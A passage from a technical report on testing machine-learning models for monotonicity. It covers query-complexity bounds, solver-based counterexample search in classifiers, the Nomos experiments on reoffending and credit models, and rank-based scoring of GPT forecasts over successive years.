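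Features with many values, such as income in 100 bands, take more queries to test. In *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity* (1999), Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues gave a tester whose query count is multiplied by the logarithm of the number of values per feature and by the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri later removed the factor for outputs. For yes/no outputs, *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on d-Dimensional Hypergrids* (2023) comes close to the square-root growth in queries known for yes/no features.

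The table leaves out constant factors and, in the third row, logarithmic ones.

| Inputs | Outputs | Queries that suffice | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| n positions in order | any values | log(εn)/ε | the same |
| n positions in order | t different values | (log t)/ε | nearly log t for fixed ε |
| d yes/no features | yes or no | √d/ε² | nearly √d for fixed ε |
| d features with n values each | any values | (d log n)/ε | the same unless ε is tiny |

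### Rare faults, missing answers and free text

A function very close to monotone may pass all these tests. Suppose the loan program approves everyone except one applicant, who has ten of the twenty features. The program's distance from monotone is about one in a million. Only ten of the cube's 10,485,760 edges are reversed, those connecting this applicant to applicants with one feature fewer. The edge tester would need about 1.15 million random pairs for a two-thirds chance of hitting one of them, which takes more queries than checking every possible application once. For faults this rare, a solver with access to the trained model's internals may do better by searching for a counterexample directly.

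The bounds also weight every possible input equally. Most random combinations of twenty features contain about ten of them, but a bank's real applicants may look different, so a fault that affects few combinations may affect many people. *Testable Testing* (2026) defines a function's distance from monotonicity for any distribution of inputs, as the smallest probability that it disagrees with some monotone function on an input drawn from that distribution. This distance can be small under equal weights but large for real applicants.

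The proofs assume that every query gets an answer and that the answer doesn't vary. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) considers an opponent who can erase values during the test. If the opponent can erase one value per query, no number of queries is enough to test whether a list is in order. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, …, for example, each value is out of order with only one other, and the opponent can erase that one as soon as the tester reads its partner. If erasures are rare enough relative to ε, about log(εn)/ε queries are still enough. A model's refusals would have the same effect as erasures if they hid one half of a reversed pair, though a model that declines some questions isn't necessarily an opponent of this kind.

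For free text, even the distance is hard to define. There is no complete list of possible hotel reviews over which to compute a fraction, and the tester knows the order only for pairs that someone has written. The failure rate among those pairs is still useful, but the tester can't use the theorems to convert it into a distance for all reviews.

### Choosing dates and thresholds

With only a few dates, the tester should ask about all of them and compare every pair, but the choice of dates still matters. Fluri and colleagues left gaps of three or four years between their dates, so they could not detect a reversal between 2028 and 2029. Asking about five consecutive years could have detected reversals over short gaps, but not one that appears only over a decade.

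When there are many possible dates, the results support using both short and long gaps around several randomly chosen dates. Around January 2030, a tester could add deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 months later. To get the proven guarantee, the tester can instead use the midpoints of a binary search. For 300 monthly deadlines and ε = 0.1, eleven searches need at most 81 different questions, because they share many midpoints.

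Thresholds should be mixed in the same way. If the questions ask about "at least N deaths", setting N to 1,000, 1,010, 1,100, 2,000 and 10,000 tests both small and large steps. Using only 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 would leave small steps untested. If the inputs have several features, some pairs should differ in one feature and others in several, with every change in the same direction.

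## Searching for counterexamples in trained classifiers

The testers in the previous section pick inputs at random, so if few pairs violate monotonicity, most queries find no violation. A solver can search for a violating pair directly, but it needs the model's rules or weights. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this requirement for black-box classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "loan" and "no loan". They train a simple model to imitate the classifier, use a solver to search the imitation for violating pairs, and test those pairs on the original.

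### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

Write M(x) for the class that the model predicts for an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ. Sharma and Wehrheim define two kinds of monotonicity in a feature i:

- weak: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal, then M(x) ≤ M(x′);
- strong: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then M(x) ≤ M(x′), whatever the other features are.

The strong form is much more restrictive than it looks. Like Boetius and Leue's definition, it lets the other features vary freely, so applicants with equal incomes must get equal loans. A program that is strongly monotone in income therefore can't use any other feature. If it were also strongly monotone in the length of the applicant's work contract, it couldn't use income either, so it would have to offer everyone the same loan.

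For this reason, people who ask for monotonicity usually want the weak form. All the loan tests described so far, which copy an application and change only the income, test weak monotonicity.

Group monotonicity covers several features at once. A model is weakly group monotone if raising any features in the group, while keeping all features outside it equal, never lowers the prediction. The bail tests that changed two attributes of a criminal record checked this property. Any violation of weak group monotonicity includes a step where raising a single feature lowers the prediction. Suppose the loan shrinks when income rises from 30 to 40 and contract length from 9 to 12. Then it must shrink either when income rises alone or when contract length rises afterwards. One more query, with income 40 and contract length 9, shows at which step. The strong group form lets the features outside the group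 vary freely, so by the argument above the prediction can depend only on the features inside it.

### Verification-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate their method with a bank that offers no loan, a medium loan or a high one. They start from five past applicants and a decision tree, which is a classifier that asks a series of yes/no questions about the features. The tree's predictions depend on income, in thousands of dollars, and on contract length:

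| | Income below 30 | Income from 30 to below 50 | Income of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract below 10 | no loan | high | high |
| Contract of 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

The tree is weakly monotone in income, because the loan never shrinks as income rises. It isn't weakly monotone in contract length, because an applicant with an income of 30 gets a high loan with a contract length of 9 but only a medium one with a contract length of 10.

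The tree still classifies all five past applicants correctly, and among those five a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. The two applicants with contracts below 10 had incomes of 25 and 17.8, so no past applicant falls into either of the "high" cells in the top row, and the tree's predictions there don't conflict with the data. A model can therefore violate monotonicity even if its training data are monotone.

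To find the violation automatically, the method turns each path through the tree into a logical rule. One rule is "if contract < 10 and income ≥ 30, then class = 2", where 0 stands for no loan, 1 for medium and 2 for high. It writes out the rules twice, with separate variables for two applicants, which is the self-composition described earlier. Then it adds three conditions that describe a violation:

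```
contract1 <= contract2
income1 == income2
class1 > class2
```

Z3 is a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. Here it returns the pair above, with an income of 30 and contract lengths of 9 and 10.

In this example the tester can read the tree. For a black-box model, the tester first has to build one:

1. Query the model on a set of inputs. In the experiments, 90% of these were random and 10% came from the training data.
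2. Train a decision tree on the model's answers, so that the tree imitates the model.
3. Ask Z3 for a pair of inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity.
4. Vary this pair to obtain more candidates.
5. Run the real model on the candidates, and stop if one of them is a counterexample.
6. Otherwise, add the inputs on which the tree and the model disagreed to the tree's training data, and go back to step 2.

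The search stops after about 1,000 candidates, or earlier if Z3 finds no new ones. Because of step 5, every reported violation is real, even if the tree imitates the model poorly. But a monotone tree doesn't show whether the model is monotone.

Step 6 improves the tree at inputs where its errors led the solver to a false counterexample. If a pair of inputs violates monotonicity on the tree but not on the model, the tree and the model must give different outputs for at least one of those inputs. Each failed candidate pair therefore provides at least one correction.

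The paper gives two ways to vary a pair in step 4. One forbids a value that Z3 has already used, so after a contract length of 9, Z3 returns 8, then 7, and so on. The other forces one of the two applicants down a different branch of the tree. For weak monotonicity in contract length, switching branches finds nothing new in the loan tree, because only the two cells in the middle column conflict. It works better for strong monotonicity, where the incomes may differ. For example, if the first applicant must have a contract of at least 10, Z3 can choose two applicants with a contract length of 10 and incomes of 50 and 40, who get a high and a medium loan. In the experiments, switching branches produced, on average, a larger share of real counterexamples than forbidding values for strong monotonicity, but a smaller share for weak monotonicity.

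### Adaptive random testing and property-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim compared their method with two others. One was property-based testing, in which the tester writes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a tool generates random inputs that meet the input condition and checks whether the outputs meet theirs. They used Hypothesis, a Python version of QuickCheck.

Adaptive random testing tries to spread the tests evenly over the possible inputs. No version existed for monotonicity, so they designed one. It starts with 100 random pairs that meet the input condition. It then repeatedly draws 50 more and keeps the one that is furthest from the pairs already chosen, until it has 1,000. The distance between two pairs is

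½ × (difference between their lengths) + ½ × (distance between their midpoints),

where the length of a pair is the distance between its two inputs.

The first term favours a mix of short and long steps, which the theory of query bounds also supports. But the formula doesn't account for the direction of a step. With two features, for example, one pair might go from (4, 5) to (6, 5) and another from (5, 4) to (5, 6). Both have length 2 and midpoint (5, 5), so the distance between them is zero, even though each pair tests a different feature. Including direction in the formula might have made this method a stronger competitor.

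Neither competitor uses the model's answers to decide which pair to try next. Verification-based testing does, through the tree.

### Results on 90 models

The experiment used nine learning algorithms and ten public data sets, which gave 90 models. Eight of the algorithms were standard ones from scikit-learn, a Python library. The ninth was LightGBM, which adds up the scores of many decision trees and can train them under monotonicity constraints. The data sets had between 4 and 24 features, and the monotone group contained between 2 and 10 of them. In the Adult data set, for example, the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, and the monotone group was age, weekly working hours, capital gains and education. The experimenters tested each model for weak group monotonicity, using at most 1,000 test cases per model. They ran the whole experiment ten times and averaged the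 results.

The table gives the number of models, out of ten per algorithm, in which each method found a violation.

| Learning algorithm | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Random forest | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| AdaBoost | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 8 | 7 | 5 |
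| Neural network | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 90 models | 68 | 58 | 42 |

Verification-based testing also took the least time on every model, even including the time to train the trees, and on average it tried the fewest pairs before finding a violation. But the pair count leaves out the queries used to train the first tree. A tester who pays per query would have to include them, which would reduce the advantage.

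The imitation was often good enough from the start. For 27 models, the tree needed no retraining before the method found a real counterexample.

The new method missed violations in nine models where at least one competing method found one, so at least 77 of the 90 models were not monotone. Among the 80 models from ordinary algorithms, at least 75 were not monotone. The true numbers may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that a model is monotone.

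All nine misses came from two data sets, six from ERA and three from ESL. The models had low accuracy on both, below 30% on ERA and below 62% on ESL. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the data were hard to generalise from, and that the trees generalised differently from the models. Low accuracy alone can't explain the misses, because the tree learns the model's answers rather than the correct ones, and even a model that is usually wrong can be easy to imitate. The misses do show that the method depends on how well the tree imitates the model. They also show that it is worth testing some random pairs as well, since these found counterexamples for all six of the ordinary ERA models on which the tree-based search failed.

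### Why logistic regression fails the test

Eight violations in ten logistic regression models may seem odd, because for two classes such a model is always monotone in each feature. It computes a score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and predicts the higher class if the score is above zero. Raising a feature with a positive weight can only raise the score, and raising one with a negative weight can only lower it. If the model breaks the required order, at least one weight in the monotone group must have the opposite sign from the one that the testers assumed.

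The search needed 37 rounds of retraining on average to find a counterexample in the logistic regression model for Adult. Adult has two classes, so the model must have learned a negative weight for age, working hours, capital gains or education to produce one. A small negative weight would explain the long search, because it moves the score very little and the prediction changes only if the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the class boundary.

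A wrong sign can have several causes. If two features rise and fall together in the data, a model may give one too much weight and compensate with a negative weight on the other. The assumed direction may also be wrong. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the monotone features from earlier work and their own assumptions about each subject, so a counterexample proves that the model is not monotone in the way they assumed, but not that its predictions are wrong.

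The same reasoning applies to the support vector machines, which were also linear and violated the requirement on nine data sets. It doesn't apply to naive Bayes, which in this experiment assumed that each feature follows a bell curve within each class. If the two curves have different widths, the score is a quadratic function of the feature and must switch between rising and falling at some point, though possibly outside the feature's realistic range.

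With three or more classes, even logistic regression can give predictions that rise and then fall as an input increases. Each class has its own linear score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. If the scores at income x are 0 for a low loan, x − 1 for a high loan and 2x − 4 for a medium loan, the prediction is low up to x = 1, high from 1 to 3, and medium above 3. At least one data set in the experiment must have had more than two classes, because an accuracy below 30% with only two would be far worse than guessing.

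### The violations in LightGBM

The LightGBM models were the hardest test for the search, because their training was supposed to rule out violations. Verification-based testing found counterexamples in two of them, after an average of 35 rounds of retraining for the Automobile data set and 18 for Auto-MPG. The other two methods found none, which suggests that violating pairs were rare. Sharma and Wehrheim report that LightGBM failed to guarantee monotonicity but don't explain why.

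The number of classes may be the reason. A program of this type usually handles three or more classes by building a separate series of trees for each class. A constraint can make every class's score rise with income, but the class with the highest score may still move in the wrong direction:

| | Score for low | Score for medium | Score for high | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 | high |
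| Income 40 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | medium |

All three invented scores rise, yet the loan falls from high to medium. Other software prevents this. The code in scikit-learn's *gradient boosting* source file stops with an error if a user requests monotonic constraints for a multiclass model. H2O, another machine-learning platform, supports constraints only for a short list of settings, none of them for three or more classes, according to its documentation page *monotone_constraints*. If the Automobile and Auto-MPG models had more than two classes, the same effect could explain their violations, but this is unconfirmed.

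### Later search methods

The Paderborn group turned its method into a general tool, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which lets the tester state any property as an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. The tool can also use a neural network instead of a decision tree as the imitation. The group's experiments with it tested properties other than monotonicity.

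In *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions*, Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues (2023) tested monotonicity again by applying the tool to four learned functions that combine several numbers into one, as an average does. The tool found monotonicity violations in all four, and property-based testing found them in three. Across eleven properties, the tool found 30 violations and property-based testing found 22. For monotonicity, the two methods differed on only one function, so most of the evidence for the tool's method still comes from the experiment with 90 models.

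Testers can also save time by skipping runs that can't reveal a violation. If a loan program rejects the weaker of two applicants, it can't violate monotonicity on that pair, so there is no need to run it on the stronger one. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (2025) applies this idea to Nomos, the testing tool of Christakis and colleagues. The modified tool reorders the runs so that it can skip the slower ones, and it finds the same number of faults in a median of 33% less time.

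A tester with access to a model's internals can search the model itself instead of an imitation. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gave the Z3 solver a complete model of 100 decision trees that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The model was trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Stronger shaking should never reduce the predicted risk, but within a second Z3 found a case in which raising the peak ground acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the model's score by 0.15. Kumar confirmed every counterexample on the original model, because the solver uses exact arithmetic and the model uses rounded numbers, and that difference could produce a false counterexample.

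Kumar found violations in these models without a solver, by varying the shaking at 120 sampled combinations of the other features. The ordinary models of this type violated monotonicity at all 120. Violations were common partly because Kumar compared numerical scores, where any small dip counts, while Sharma and Wehrheim compared classes, where a dip counts only if it changes the predicted class.

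Z3's main contribution was to prove that a second model, which Kumar trained under monotonicity constraints, has no violations within the chosen ranges of the four features. The direct approach, with two copies of the whole model, took 480 seconds, while checking the 100 trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. Checking trees separately is valid because the model adds up their scores, and a sum of functions that never fall can't fall either. If one tree's score does fall, that doesn't prove a violation, because a rise in another tree may offset it. The result is consistent with the explanation above for LightGBM, since the model has only two classes, but it concerns a different program, XGBoost.

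According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with ReLU units, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, is monotone. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide whether every such network is monotone in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Individual networks may still be easy to verify.

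## Stating the property and testing it automatically: the Nomos experiments

Someone has to write a property in a form that a program can check before software can search for counterexamples. Christakis and colleagues designed a language called Nomos for this. The tester describes a property in about a dozen lines, and the software turns them into a program that tests the model. In 2022 they tried it on models for five kinds of task: predictions from tables, image recognition, speech recognition, judging the sentiment of text, and playing a computer game.

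### Writing down the felony property

One of their datasets comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Christakis and colleagues didn't test COMPAS itself. They trained their own models on the data to predict a low, medium or high risk, and expected that the risk would not fall if a person had committed more felonies. In Nomos, with the variables renamed for clarity, the property looks like this:

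```
input person;
var felonies := getFeat(person, 1);
var raised := felonies + randInt(1, 10);
var worse := setFeat(person, 1, raised);
requires raised <= 20;
output risk1;
output risk2;
{
    risk1 = predict(person)
    risk2 = predict(worse)
}
ensures risk1 <= risk2;
```

The specification takes a person as input, reads the number of felonies (feature 1), adds a random whole number from 1 to 10, and makes a copy of the person with the new total. The "requires" line is the precondition, which limits the inputs to test. Here it caps the total at 20 to exclude unrealistic criminal records. The lines in braces are ordinary Python code that runs the model on both versions of the person. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. An output of 0 means low risk, 1 means medium and 2 means high.

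"Requires" and "ensures" correspond to "assume" and "assert" in the self-composed loan program, but Nomos checks them only on examples. The code in braces can call the model any number of times, and testers can add their own functions, such as one that blurs a picture.

### The test loop

Nomos translates the specification into a Python program that is five to six times as long. For the felony property, this program picks a random person from the test set, the data kept out of training, and adds the felonies. If the total is above the cap of 20, the program discards the attempt without counting it as a test and draws again. Otherwise it runs the model on the person with and without the added felonies, and records a bug if adding them lowers the predicted risk. The program stops after a fixed number of tests.

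Random draws sometimes repeat, so the program also removes duplicate bugs. For each bug, it computes a hash, a short code, from the random choices used to generate the inputs. In this example, those choices are the person and the number of added felonies. Bugs with the same hash count as one. This is simpler than comparing the inputs themselves, which can be as complicated as the full state of a game.

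Two bugs may still have the same cause. Suppose a model predicts medium risk for a certain person with up to five felonies and low risk with six or more. If the person has two felonies, adding any number from 4 to 10 exposes the drop, so this one fault produces seven unique bugs. The counts below are therefore counts of failing pairs, and a model with 600 of them doesn't necessarily have more separate faults than one with 60.

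### Digits, speech and hotel reviews

The felony property is monotonicity in one feature. Nomos can also express properties for inputs that have no such feature to raise or lower. One such property is that a model that reads a blurred handwritten digit correctly should also read the sharp original correctly. Blurring may change almost every pixel, and no single number in the input measures how blurred the picture is.

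Unlike the earlier checks in this report, this one uses the correct answer, which Nomos looks up in the dataset. Every violation is a sharp digit that the model misread, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have counted it as an error. The comparison also shows that the model could read the same digit from a blurred copy. The model was 97% accurate, so about 150 of 5,000 random tests would start from a digit that it misread. Nomos found an average of 22.4 unique cases in which the model read the blurred copy correctly.

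A similar property compares short spoken commands with copies that have added white noise. The speech model was 84% accurate, so about 800 of 5,000 tests would start from a command it misclassified. Nomos found an average of only 14.2 unique cases in which the model misclassified the original but classified the noisy copy correctly.

The hotel-review test appends a second guest's complaints to a review and needs no correct answers. A language encoder turns the review into 512 numbers, which a neural network uses to classify the review as positive or negative. An added complaint can change any of these numbers, so the tester can't state the property in terms of a single number. Christakis and colleagues wrote four versions of the test: adding complaints, deleting complaints, adding praise and deleting praise. Each version produced between 756 and 876 unique bugs, so at least 15% of the tests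 failed. Some of these may be false alarms because, as noted earlier, a section for complaints can contain praise.

### The moon landing

The game in the experiments is a simulated moon landing. The craft has to land on its two legs and crashes if its body touches the ground. The model is a policy, a neural network that chooses which engine to fire at each moment of the descent. It learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

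Counting crashes alone could penalize the policy for starting positions from which no pilot might be able to land. The test therefore compares each start with an easier one, in which the ground is lower and the craft has more time. A policy that can land from the harder start should also be able to land from the easier one.

The engines don't always fire with the same strength, so one lucky or unlucky game could decide the comparison. Nomos therefore plays ten games from each start and requires at least as many landings from the easier start. Games are paired across the two starts, and both games in a pair use the same random seed, so that differences in luck don't favour either start. Each test consists of twenty games, which makes this a 20-safety property. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, notes that it would be a 2-safety property if a single call returned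 the results of all ten games from one start. Even a single game involves many decisions by the network, so the value of k depends on what the tester counts as one run.

Enişer, who also worked on Nomos, explains why a violation proves that a crash was avoidable. He counts one start as easier than another if, for any policy on the harder start, some policy on the easier start succeeds with every seed for which the first policy succeeded. So if a policy lands from the harder start but crashes from the easier one with the same seed, some other policy would have landed from the easier start with that seed. If a policy plays ten games from each start with the same ten seeds and lands more often from the harder one, it must have crashed this way with at least one seed.

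However, the crash may be avoidable only with hindsight, because the pilot can't know in advance how the engines will behave. A decision that leads to a crash with one seed may still be the best choice overall. Enişer therefore distinguishes failing on a particular seed from having a higher overall probability of failure than necessary. In his experiments, most starts with the first kind of failure also had the second.

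### Results

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties and ran 5,000 tests for each, repeating this with ten random seeds. For 24 of the 30, they found at least one model that violated the property. The version they published in 2023 added a simulated two-legged robot that walks over rough ground. The robot violated both of its properties, which brought the total to 26 of 32.

The table gives the average number of unique bugs per 5,000 tests for the models trained on tabular data. The second dataset describes German credit applicants. A larger loan request, a worse credit history or higher instalments relative to disposable income should not make credit more likely. Longer employment or a better job should not make it less likely. "Up" means that the test raised the feature or changed it from "no" to "yes". For credit history, "up" means a worse history.

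| Feature | Neural network, up | Neural network, down | Decision tree, up | Decision tree, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reoffending** | | | | |
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Repeat offender | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violent repeat offender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
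| **Credit** | | | | |
| Amount requested | 0.0 | 0.0 | 122.3 | 75.4 |
| Credit history | 78.1 | 122.8 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| Years employed | 13.5 | 30.9 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| Instalment rate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Job level | 47.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two models for predicting reoffending learned from the same data and were about equally accurate, at 74% for the network and 72% for the tree, but they failed different tests. Adding misdemeanours exposed 619.7 bugs in the network and none in the tree, while adding priors exposed almost none in the network and 90 in the tree. A tester therefore can't assume that a property holds for one model because it held for another with similar accuracy.

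Most violations appeared in tens or hundreds of unique tests. Christakis and colleagues contrast this with fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to ordinary software and often need millions of tests to find a bug. But some violations were rare. An average of 0.5 means the ten runs found five bugs in total, so at least five runs of 5,000 tests each found none. There may therefore be rare violations even where the table shows zero.

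The experimenters trained these small models themselves. The reoffending network had about 1,100 parameters and the credit network about 1,400. The experiments show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee these properties, but not how often the scoring programs that courts and banks use would violate them.

### Why adding and removing felonies gave different counts

"More felonies should not lower the risk" and "fewer felonies should not raise it" are the same requirement. Suppose a model gives a person a medium risk with two felonies and a low risk with six. Adding four felonies to the first record lowers the risk, and removing four from the second raises it. Any pair of inputs that violates one property also violates the other when the order is reversed. However, testing found 42.9 bugs in the neural network when felonies increased and none when they decreased.

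The difference can arise because each test starts from a real person in the test set. The invented model above lowers the risk at six felonies. If nobody in the test set has more than three, a test that decreases the number never reaches six and so misses the fault. A test that increases the number can find it, since seven of the ten possible increases from two felonies reach six or more.

The training data may make this worse. If few people in the data have many felonies, the model has few examples to learn from and is more likely to make errors on such records. Adding up to ten felonies produces many test inputs of this kind, while removing felonies produces inputs closer to common records.

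Removing duplicates can also widen the gap. If only 100 people in the test set had a felony, and each had exactly one, there would be 100 different ways to remove felonies, so the program could report at most 100 unique bugs from removals, however many tests it ran. Adding one to ten felonies would give ten different tests for almost everyone in the test set. Removing duplicates could therefore explain part of the gap for misdemeanours, where the network had 619.7 bugs in one direction and 4.0 in the other, but it could not explain a count of exactly zero.

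The moon landing has an even larger gap in the opposite direction. Making the start easier produced 124.5 bugs, and making it harder produced 3,334.5. The starting positions came from π-fuzz, an earlier tool from the same group, which took random walks through the game for two hours and kept a varied set of positions. A start from which the policy loses all ten games can't fail the easier-start test, because the policy can't do worse, and a start from which it wins all ten can't fail the harder-start test, because it can't do better. A collection with many starts from which the policy usually crashes could therefore produce this pattern.

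It makes sense to run both directions and treat them as two samples for one property. A tester could also generate starting inputs across the whole permitted range, including records missing from the test set. But many of these records may be unrealistic, and a fault that appears only at 15 felonies may affect hardly anyone.

### Properties that held because the model ignored the feature

For six of the 22 properties stated for the tables, none of the trained models produced a violation. Four of these six were the two directions for "repeat offender" and the two for the instalment rate, and Christakis and colleagues found that these features almost never affected the output. As with the forecaster that always answers 50%, passing doesn't show that the model has learned how instalments relate to credit risk.

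Neither model has the other two properties, which are that removing felonies, or removing the label "violent repeat offender", should not raise the risk. Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data was enough to make the models satisfy them. But by their own counts, both models violated the same requirements in the other direction, where adding felonies or the label should not lower the risk. The removal tests didn't start from the inputs that would have revealed these violations.

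Counting each pair of opposite directions once reduces the 22 properties for tables to 11. For nine of these, at least one model violated the property. The other two held in both models, but only because the models ignored the features involved. Counting how often the output changes at all would help a tester recognise such cases.

### Later tools

Running 5,000 tests took a few seconds for a decision tree but 5 to 20 minutes for most of the neural networks, and querying the model took 93% to 99% of the networks' time. This is why *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* looks for runs to skip. In one of its examples, the policy has won six of eight games from the harder start of the moon landing and two of seven from the easier one. Even if it wins the last three games from the easier start, it will have only five wins there, so the test has already failed and the tool skips the five games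 left across both starts. For the digits, once the model has classified the sharp image correctly, the property holds whatever its answer on the blurred one, so the tool can skip that run. It skipped 47% of all runs in the digit tests.

The Nomos group also extended the language to models that translate code between programming languages. *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) specifies 62 properties of such models. Some need only one run. For example, a program translated from Java to C++ should keep the same number of "if" conditions. Others compare two translations. In Enişer's example, renaming a function's parameter should not change how many parameters the translated function has. These examples require equality, so they show that Nomos is useful beyond monotonicity but don't add evidence about monotonicity.

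Other groups have built tools for particular kinds of model. *LLMORPH* (2026) is an open-source program that tests language models with 36 of the 191 metamorphic relations Cho and colleagues collected. *Gimitest* (2026) tests policies learned by reinforcement learning, and its methods include metamorphic relations, partly because of earlier results with π-fuzz.

None of these tests can prove that a property holds for every input. Christakis and colleagues suggest that verifiers could start from Nomos specifications. But VNN-LIB, the usual file format for neural-network verifiers, can't express hyperproperties, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), so a tester can't give a verifier the felony property as written. The helper networks of Boetius and Leue and the duplicated network of Athavale and colleagues are two ways around this limitation.

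## Language models asked for the same quantity in successive years

Unlike the classifiers in the Nomos experiments, which were small models each trained for one task, language models can forecast almost any quantity a user asks about. Fluri and colleagues tested whether such forecasts from the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were monotone over time. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the rates below are historical.

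### The 50 questions

Fluri and colleagues wrote some of the questions themselves and had GPT-4 generate similar ones, which they filtered by hand. The questions concern sports records, the number of people who have accomplished some feat, and the total number of times something has happened. Since GPT-4 helped write the questions, they may have been unusually easy for it. Fluri and colleagues argue that this could only make the model look more consistent than it was.

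The model received each year's question separately, without its answers for the other years. The prompt included an instruction to consider several views before giving a single number, and one worked example about how many people will have climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. The example starts from 44 climbers in 2021 and an estimated two or three more each year, then adds 2.5 × 9 to get 66.5, or about 67.

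This kind of reasoning can produce a reversal even if each answer looks sensible. Suppose the model uses a rate of three new climbers a year when asked about 2032 and two a year when asked about 2036. Its forecasts would be 44 + 3 × 11 = 77 for 2032 and 44 + 2 × 15 = 74 for 2036. Both rates lie within the range in the example, but the total can't fall. The same two rates would cause no reversal between 2025 and 2028, where the forecasts would be 56 and 58. If the models' errors arose this way, forecasts for distant years would be more prone to reversals than forecasts for near ones.

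The experimenters ran each query three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, and took the median answer. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, but OpenAI's models gave somewhat varied answers even at 0. If a response didn't end in a valid number, the experimenters used the median of the others. They queried each model 750 times at temperature 0 and 1,500 times at 0.5.

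### Scoring a sequence by its ranks

To measure how far each sequence was from the required order, Fluri and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, written ρ. It compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years. For a quantity that must rise, ρ is 1 if every forecast is higher than the one before and −1 if every forecast is lower. For a quantity that must fall, such as the sprint record, they reversed the list of years, so that 1 again means the correct order. Their violation magnitude is

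(1 − ρ)/2,

which is 0 for the correct order and 1 for a complete reversal.

When all n forecasts are different, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a forecast's actual rank and the rank it should have. For five forecasts this becomes 1 − Σd²/20, so the violation magnitude is Σd²/40. Here is the calculation for an invented set of sprint forecasts, with the slowest time ranked first:

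| Year | Forecast (s) | Actual rank | Required rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.55 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2028 | 9.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2032 | 9.52 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2036 | 9.45 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2040 | 9.40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, which gives ρ = 0.9 and a violation magnitude of 0.05.

The headline results cover only "strong" violations, those with a magnitude above 0.2, so they don't count a broken sequence like this one. In a post about the paper, Fluri and colleagues explain that they took this threshold from the negation check, where a model reaches it when its probabilities for an event happening and not happening sum to 80%. They add that setting equivalent thresholds for different checks is a design decision.

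For five different forecasts, a strong violation requires ρ to be below 0.6. Five numbers can be ordered in 120 ways, one of which is correct. Of the 119 wrong orders, 20 have a magnitude of 0.2 or less, which is too small to count as a strong violation. These 20 are the closest to the correct order, so a fairly good forecaster may produce them more often than the other wrong orders.

Ties cause a different problem. The usual way to compute ρ gives tied values the average of the ranks they share, so a sequence with a flat stretch scores above zero even though the record is allowed to stay the same. The table compares five invented sequences:

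| Forecasts for the five years (s) | Monotone? | Violation magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 9.55, 9.50, 9.52, 9.45, 9.40 | no | 0.05 |
| 9.50, 9.52, 9.55, 9.45, 9.40 | no | 0.20 |
| 9.45, 9.55, 9.52, 9.50, 9.40 | no | 0.30 |
| 9.55, 9.55, 9.55, 9.55, 9.40 | yes | 0.15 |
| 9.55, 9.55, 9.55, 9.55, 9.55 | yes | undefined |

In the second row the record gets slower at two consecutive steps, but the violation is not strong. The fourth row is monotone but has three times the magnitude of the first. A monotone sequence with at least two different values never scores higher than the fourth row, so ties alone can't make it a strong violation. The exception is a sequence of five equal forecasts, which has no order to compare with the years, so the formula for ρ divides zero by zero. The published definition doesn't cover this case. A tester who set ρ to 0 would get a magnitude of 0.5 and record a strong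 violation for the reasonable forecast that a record will stand.

Because ρ uses only ranks, it also ignores the size of a reversal. Take two sets of forecasts for the number of people who have climbed Everest:

- 9,000, 12,000, 11,999, 15,000, 18,000
- 9,000, 14,000, 9,001, 15,000, 18,000

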